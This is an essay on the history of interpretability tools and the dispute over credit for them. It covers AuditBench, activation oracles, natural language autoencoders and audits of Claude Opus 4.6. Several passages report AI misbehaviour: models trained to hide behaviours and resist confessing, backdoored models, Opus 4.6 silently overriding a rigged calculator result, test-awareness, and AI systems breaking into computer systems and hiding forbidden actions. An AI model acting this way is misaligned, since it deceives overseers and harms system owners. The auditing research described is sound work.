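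*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test than a single model with a single secret. It contains 56 models that share 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a foreign power. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. Researchers compare tools by giving different ones to an AI agent that investigates each model.

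The most effective tools on this benchmark used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. This approach needs no access to activations, so it used neither circuits nor probes. The result may depend on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviours into the models, which strongly affected how hard the behaviours were to find. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. Varied prompts can also reveal a behaviour only if one of them triggers it.

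Audits can also use single neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, to find the neurons behind a behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They tried this on models with backdoors, which behave badly only after a particular trigger, and used the results to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They also examined models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Finding which neurons carry a behaviour is close to what the Circuits researchers set out to do, so the reverse-engineering program has a better claim to this tool than to probes.

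### Activation oracles

A person can interpret only a limited number of vectors and features, so the newest tools use a language model to describe activations in words.

The simplest way to have a model describe an activation is to insert it into a different prompt. A researcher can write "Describe the following: X", replace the vector at X with an activation saved from another text, and let the model continue. If the saved activation came from the end of "The Colosseum is in", the model might write about Rome. SelfIE and Patchscopes, two methods from 2024, both work this way. The operation is activation patching, with a second prompt written to elicit a description of the activation.

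Ordinary models are unreliable at answering questions about their own intermediate activations because they have never received one in place of a word. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, fine-tunes a model to do this, using questions whose answers the researchers already know. For example, the researchers might instruct a model to talk like a pirate, save its activations, and train a second model to answer "pirate" when given those activations and a question about the speaker's style. In December 2025 Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles. They found that the oracles answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the text that an activation came from.

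Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this kind of training works only where researchers can obtain the right answers. Auditors most want to know things that nobody has the answer to, such as whether a model is hiding something, so the oracle has to generalise from training examples about pirates to questions about deception.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided the need for known answers by scoring each description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. The method uses two copies of the model under study:

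1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's vector and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation.
4. Training also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

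The last step uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high reward, because one cannot calculate a gradient through a choice of words. The researchers measure success by the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

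The reward does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. This alone brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language. The two copies could still have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

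During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped researchers find out why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. In one prompt, they mentioned it even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples in the data.

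In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool that Opus 4.6 had to use. The tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive anyone. They checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question and outweighed a feature for the tool's result. A circuit-tracing tool therefore contributed to a real audit by testing an explanation that a quicker tool had suggested.

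Researchers can also use the descriptions to make steering vectors. Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about grabbing a carrot with the word "rabbit". The researchers took the description at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

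### How far to trust the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often produce false claims. For example, one wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. False claims were usually related to the subject of the text, and claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

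These checks all concern the input text, which anyone can look up. It is much harder to establish whether a description is right about a model's unspoken beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this indirectly for one such belief, that the model is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description at any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted as test-aware was higher on tests than in ordinary use, and it fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

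This supports using the method to compare groups of transcripts. It is weaker evidence that any single description is accurate, such as one suggesting that Opus 4.6 took a blackmail scenario for "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That description fits the situation, but a plausible made-up description would fit it too.

The correct answer is more certain in the auditing test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit the model from Marks's hidden-goal experiment. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with the comparison tools, and they could do so without the training data that earlier successes had depended on.

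Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as following from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whose output was still hard to read. Like sparse autoencoders, the method compresses an activation into something interpretable and checks the result by rebuilding the activation. But reading activations by putting them into a prompt comes from the line of work that includes Patchscopes and activation oracles. Neither part of the design requires knowing which components compute what. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, a pair of models that translate activations into text and back, so it would probably have appeared in 2026 without Anthropic's team. Anthropic's team applied it to much larger models and tested it in audits.

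### What Anthropic uses in production

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that describe activations in text. According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, whereas fully explaining its mechanisms has proved difficult. His team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is reasonable because the tools can invent details.

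Lindsey's second reason for the team's change of priorities is that AI systems, including Claude, had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade. Investigators want to know what in the situation led the model to act as it did, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal this. The team has put much of its recent effort into these investigations.

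### The people who built the tools

Many of the people behind this work had been hired to reverse-engineer models or had become known for doing so. Jack Lindsey helped develop attribution graphs before his team ran the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, and he also co-wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders. Arthur Conmy, who automated circuit discovery with ACDC, worked on AuditBench. Goodfire's authors include Atticus Geiger, who searched for algorithms inside BERT in 2020.

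DeepMind's team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Sonnet 4.5 audit suited mechanistic interpretability researchers "despite not being mech interp", because they are used to working with model internals. They add that designing a careful patching experiment is similar to choosing which words to change in a prompt. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should measure their progress on practical tasks, citing the same audit, in which simple steering did better than more complex methods.

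This is good evidence that the program trained and employed people who could do the work. It also placed them inside companies, where they could examine models before release. No university group could have run the Sonnet 4.5 experiments in time. But it does not show that only circuit research teaches these skills. Giulianelli's team learned to probe a language model's activations and was already altering them in 2018, and Li's team also moved from probing to steering. A company that had hired such people instead would have had staff who could write two prompts and subtract the activations for one from those for the other. It is less certain that any company would have built a team that size around probes alone, because only reverse engineering offered the prospect of fully understanding AI systems.

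## The dispute over credit, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began arguing in public about the program's share of the credit in 2023, well before companies used these tools in audits. Some said the newer community had renamed other people's methods. Others said useful tools come from starting with a high-level concept, and that circuits were a distraction. The program's defenders answered that it had given the field people, skills and ambition, regardless of who had developed each method first.

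### Casper's list of renamed ideas

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made an early and detailed case for the first view in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), a post in a series that judged interpretability research by its usefulness to engineers. He argued that people working on interpretability for AI safety had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several established lines of research. He had recently co-written a survey of the whole field, in which only one of the 21 subsections was about circuits and only four drew substantially on work from the safety community. Yet he had often heard members of that community advise newcomers to start projects instead of spending much time reading.

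Casper's longest example was superposition. Since 2012, machine learning researchers had used the word "entanglement" for representations that mix several things across the same neurons. Olah and colleagues discussed polysemantic neurons in 2017 and 2020 with little reference to that literature, though Casper noted that a 2022 paper from the program covered it much better. He thought the two groups were working on the same problem under different names.

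He also argued that contrast-consistent search was really "contrastive probing", and that the paper introducing it did not engage with earlier research on probes, even though other researchers had already trained probes without labels. He compared guessing what a circuit does to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples of what they should do. Textbooks in that field explain why its methods do not yet work on large problems.

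Several readers agreed with Casper, and one added that causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of circuits, seemed close to earlier work by Geiger's group. Another reader thought it "far too strong" to call the link with program synthesis a reinvention, and pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to useful theories. Casper replied that toy work should eventually produce competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research. He was also applying that standard in his own work, including a paper that tested whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a network. He discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP (2023) that May.

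Casper's charge is convincing for contrast-consistent search, which is a probe with a new loss. It is weaker for superposition, which is a theory of why the mixture described by "entanglement" occurs and makes testable predictions. Most of his examples are ideas and names, and only contrast-consistent search is evidence of who built the tools.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe traced the disagreement to the word "mechanistic", which they found people using in four ways. The first two columns of the table give their definitions, and the other columns apply them to three methods from earlier sections.

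| Meaning | What it covers | Sentence probes, 2016 | Patching by Vig's team, 2020 | "Love" minus "Hate", 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No | Yes |
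| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Steering gets a "no" in the first row because it changes a model's behaviour without explaining how the model produces it. None of the three methods is mechanistic in both narrow senses, but the discovery of induction heads is. Probes are mechanistic by definition under either broad meaning, so a survey that lists them as mechanistic methods classifies them but doesn't show whose work led to them.

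Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how the word "mechanistic" came to have so many meanings. In 2020, machine learning was mostly about images. At ICML that year, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any language-processing conference. Researchers interpreting image classifiers mostly used saliency maps, so circuits were new and important to them, but language researchers already had probes, studies of single neurons and causal interventions. The language researchers' interpretability workshop, founded in 2018, quickly became one of the most popular at any language-processing conference.

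The program turned to language models in 2021 without engaging these researchers. Many of its recruits joined because they feared that AI might cause a catastrophe, and they came from outside language research or outside machine learning altogether. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some people in the AI safety community opposed publishing because the findings might help make AI more dangerous. Many language researchers therefore did not know the newer community existed, and its members may have taken the language researchers' silence for lack of interest.

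When the newer community began to publish at conferences, language researchers complained on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Jacob Andreas, who wrote in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, a co-inventor of INLP and R-LACE, said one piece of work had been "published in the past". Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on patching with Vig in 2020, wrote that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that work included direct precedents and better baselines.

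A few posts can't show how common the problem was, and the complainants had a stake because some of the neglected work was their own. But the dates support their complaints about probes and erasure, and largely about steering. Ignoring earlier work can also make research worse. For example, a newcomer who has never heard of control tasks may trust a probe that has only memorised its labels.

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads work together, and that it excited language researchers. They also credit the newer community with the field's popularity. On their account, many of the methods came from the older field, and the newer community brought them into wider use. The charge of renaming applies mainly to that community and hardly at all to the reverse-engineering program in the narrow sense,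 whose distinctive claim was about circuits.

### The top-down case against circuits

Belinkov's complaint was about *Representation Engineering*, in which Zou and colleagues rejected neurons and circuits as the starting point. That makes the paper an odd example for anyone who blames reverse engineering for the neglect of earlier work. They wrote that the population-level view in neuroscience that inspired them "currently has no analogue in machine learning". Yet language researchers had been training classifiers on whole activation vectors since 2016, and Ettinger's team had compared its method to decoding brain activity. Zou and colleagues did cite word vectors, concept activation vectors and concept erasure, so their sources were broader than that sentence implies.

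Zou and colleagues acknowledged that reverse engineers hoped to make networks safer in the long run, but argued that top-down methods could already achieve much of this. One of Zou's co-authors, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, later made a more general case against circuits. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and argued that researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

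Hendrycks and Hiscott's most interesting argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out many unusual cases, which are often where the dangers are. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, under a billionth of the size. If so short a text captured what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller too.

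This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation of a model that one person can understand. It does not show that particular behaviours lack short explanations, since the rule that an induction head follows, for example, fits in a sentence. The argument also counts against top-down methods, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit. The truth probes that barely beat chance on sycophantic lies missed the kind of case that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

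Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued from interpretability's track record, and concluded that its returns had been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples was a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found components that seemed to be responsible for a task, but these did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed disappointing results for saliency maps and sparse autoencoders.

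Saliency maps should not be counted among the failures of mechanistic interpretability, because Olah had set circuit research apart from them. Hendrycks and Hiscott date mechanistic interpretability back more than a decade, which lets them blame the program for the failures of other research. Surveys that count probes as mechanistic make the opposite mistake, crediting the program with successful work done outside it.

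One reader of the essay questioned the division into top-down and bottom-up. His team had fine-tuned a small Llama model on the writings of Marcus Aurelius and examined 15 features specific to the new training. Removing any one of 13 of these had almost no effect. When the team grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. This is only one informal report, but both camps could claim the result, because the team got its features by decomposing the network and then studied them as a population.

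In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up the goal of complete reverse engineering. Hendrycks thanked the team in a comment, because "most people pivot quietly", and wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. In 2021, he had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems. He blamed the program's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

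Many readers disagreed with him. One distinguished a person's effect on history from how much people attach that person's name to things, and suspected that fame without much effect is common when a change is coming anyway and people need someone to gather around. That is close to Merton's view of discovery. It fits activation steering better than it fits circuits, where nobody else seems to have been pursuing the same goal on a similar scale.

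Whether top-down work was the better source of tools depends on what counts as top-down. If it means starting from a concept and looking for it in the activations, then probes, erasure and steering are all top-down tools, and top-down work was the better source. But most of the people who built these tools were language, vision and fairness researchers who had never heard of representation engineering. Zou and colleagues published after the main steering papers. They deserve credit for improving existing tools and for a name that helped the tools spread, but not for inventing them.

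### Ambition, by-products and skills

The defenders mostly accept that many of the methods were not new. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) calls sparse autoencoders an existing technique from signal processing, which Anthropic applied to language models "in parallel with others". He also says Arora and colleagues had described the basic idea of superposition in 2016. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and co-founded the company with Olah, so he had a reason to claim more credit for it.

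Amodei claims that Olah was unusual in seriously pursuing "a comprehensive effort to understand everything" that networks do. People had wanted to know why networks behaved in particular ways for nearly as long as networks had existed, but they had not organised a program around explaining all of it. Amodei and his co-founders made that program central to their new company. His claim is about scale and ambition, and it holds for the reverse-engineering program in the narrow sense. It helps explain why anyone paid for dictionaries with millions of features, but not where probes or steering came from.

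In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who had worked with Geiger on finding algorithms in BERT, gives examples of interpretability leading to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining image classifiers to build a more accurate one. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Researchers also improved steering by using causal abstraction, an existing theory of causal models that Geiger's group had applied to neural networks.

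Of these examples, only induction heads came from the reverse-engineering program. That case matters because a finding about circuits helped people who were not looking for circuits. However, it led to a better design for language models rather than a tool for inspecting or controlling them.

Potts concedes that he had no safety success story to point to. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, and neither step involved tracing a circuit. Potts was writing in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That audit might have given him a success story, though it would have been about steering.

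DeepMind's team had more first-hand experience than most with both reverse engineering and simpler tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists skills its authors think mechanistic researchers have besides working with a model's internals, such as investigating one strange behaviour in depth and testing competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The authors also think the ambitious work produced useful tools.

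They are careful about how much credit this implies. They say that the scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability", and suggest in a footnote that safety researchers who like empirical science were more likely to join the field. If so, the program partly selected people who already had the right habits, and comparing its members with other researchers would overstate what they learned from it.

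Richard Ngo defended open-ended research in a reply to the DeepMind team. He argued that one can almost never predict how an important breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict this and rejecting every plan that would take more than ten years. In his opinion, reasoning about impact drives people away from the curiosity that leads to discoveries. Rohin Shah disagreed, saying that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The team's post had granted that basic science might produce the biggest insights. But because researchers enjoy it, the team expected the field to do too much of it, and suggested checking every two weeks or so whether a line of exploration was still worth pursuing.

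If Ngo is right, some tools might be unplanned by-products of the search for circuits. The Jacobian lens may be one, since it came from a team that wanted to see a model's intermediate steps. Other tools came from curiosity about something other than circuits. The logit lens began with one person exploring GPT-2, and Turner's team found the cheese vector before it knew which parts of the network the vector affected. Ngo's argument supports giving curious people time, but not for reverse engineering in particular. It also relies on famous successes and leaves out the long projects that led nowhere.

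A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the ambitious goal was still worth pursuing. He compared simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expected future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argued that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

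As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for indirect objects with his group's recent work. The older circuit has 1,664 channels, spread across 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, and leaves out the feed-forward layers. His group can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his group trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 team explained a model that already existed. He also says that every current method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise.

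One commenter doubted that the goal was coherent, arguing that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than simpler methods give, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that each camp was right about something important but had also missed something.

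Gao's argument is about what reverse engineering could still achieve. He does not say that it produced the simpler tools, and his argument would be just as strong if all of them had come from somewhere else. The tools' separate origins remove one argument for continuing the program, but they are not a reason to abandon circuits, although critics sometimes treat them as one.

### Citations, careers and money

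Participants in this dispute argue mostly from examples, and the obvious statistics, such as citation counts, would be hard to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that popular tutorials often begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's 2022 guide attributed activation patching to the ROME paper. Readers who learn a method from such guides will tend to cite what the guides cite, so a high citation count can be evidence that the program spread a method but mislead readers about who invented it.

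Defenders could credit the reverse-engineering program with making it normal to assume that concepts are directions. The LEACE paper supports this, since it cites circuit researchers for that assumption. Even Zou and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues for the claim that networks distribute information across many neurons, but they also cite three other papers, the oldest by Geoffrey Hinton in 1984. The program seems to have made an old idea more familiar to people who might not have read the earlier literature.

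The evidence on careers is mostly testimony. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as saying that mechanistic interpretability is what most excites people about to start a doctorate. They think this enthusiasm and the available grants explain why many older researchers who study language now use the label. If they are right, counting the people who call their work mechanistic would overstate the program's growth, because some of them were doing similar work before they adopted the label.

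Academics did not always welcome the newcomers. Amodei mentions reports that ICML had turned down a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability for reasons that looked like a pretext. But Belinkov publicly invited the newer community to submit its work to language conferences, and some of its members sat on a panel in 2023 at the workshop he had co-founded. So both sides partly chose the separation, and it probably delayed the exchange of methods between them.

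To find out how much the program mattered to careers, researchers would have to follow people who nearly joined it, such as applicants whom MATS narrowly turned down, and see how many went into interpretability anyway. To find out how much it mattered to funding, they would have to know what the funders would otherwise have supported.

### What the same people might have built

A program can train many people and still reduce the supply of useful tools, if it keeps them busy with something less useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott raised this concern when they warned against overinvesting in circuits at the expense of more effective ideas. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose 40 people would have worked on interpretability without the program, all of them on simple tools such as probes and steering. With the program there are 100 people, and a share s of them work on simple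 tools. The program increases the effort that goes into those tools only if

100 × s > 40

so s must be more than 0.4. If only 30 percent of the larger group work on simple tools, the program has cost those tools ten people, even though it attracted 60 newcomers. If half do, it has added ten.

The numbers are invented, and the real share is unknown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported an impression that most of the field preferred curiosity-driven basic science to practical work, but said it was hard to tell how many people were attempting ambitious reverse engineering. It is also unclear what the newcomers would have done without the program. Many had joined because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so they might have gone into another kind of safety research and never trained a probe.

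Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of research effort diverted from other work. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a "flurry" of work following Anthropic's promising results in 2023, and cite eleven examples from 2024 alone. One is an announcement by Nora Belrose, who had led the work on LEACE and the tuned lens, that EleutherAI's team was releasing autoencoders for every layer of a Llama 3 model. Given her two earlier tools, she might have built something else useful in that time, though nobody can know. DeepMind's team concluded that autoencoders had not been useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

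As an alternative, Casper had suggested in 2023 that researchers train models to be easier to interpret from the start, and combine this with methods for analysing finished models. Many of the techniques, such as pruning unneeded connections, were simple to implement, but few people had tried them together. Gao's group did something similar two years later when it trained models with few connections to find circuits. So the reverse-engineering program did not prevent this work, though it may have started it late.

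People in the program also built simple tools while pursuing ambitious ones. The 2024 paper on the refusal direction, one of the best-known results in steering, lists Neel Nanda, Wes Gurnee and Nina Rimsky among its authors. Nanda's team spent much of that year on sparse autoencoders. The choice was probably never strictly between circuits and practical tools, but a team with limited time must still have built less of one while working on the other.
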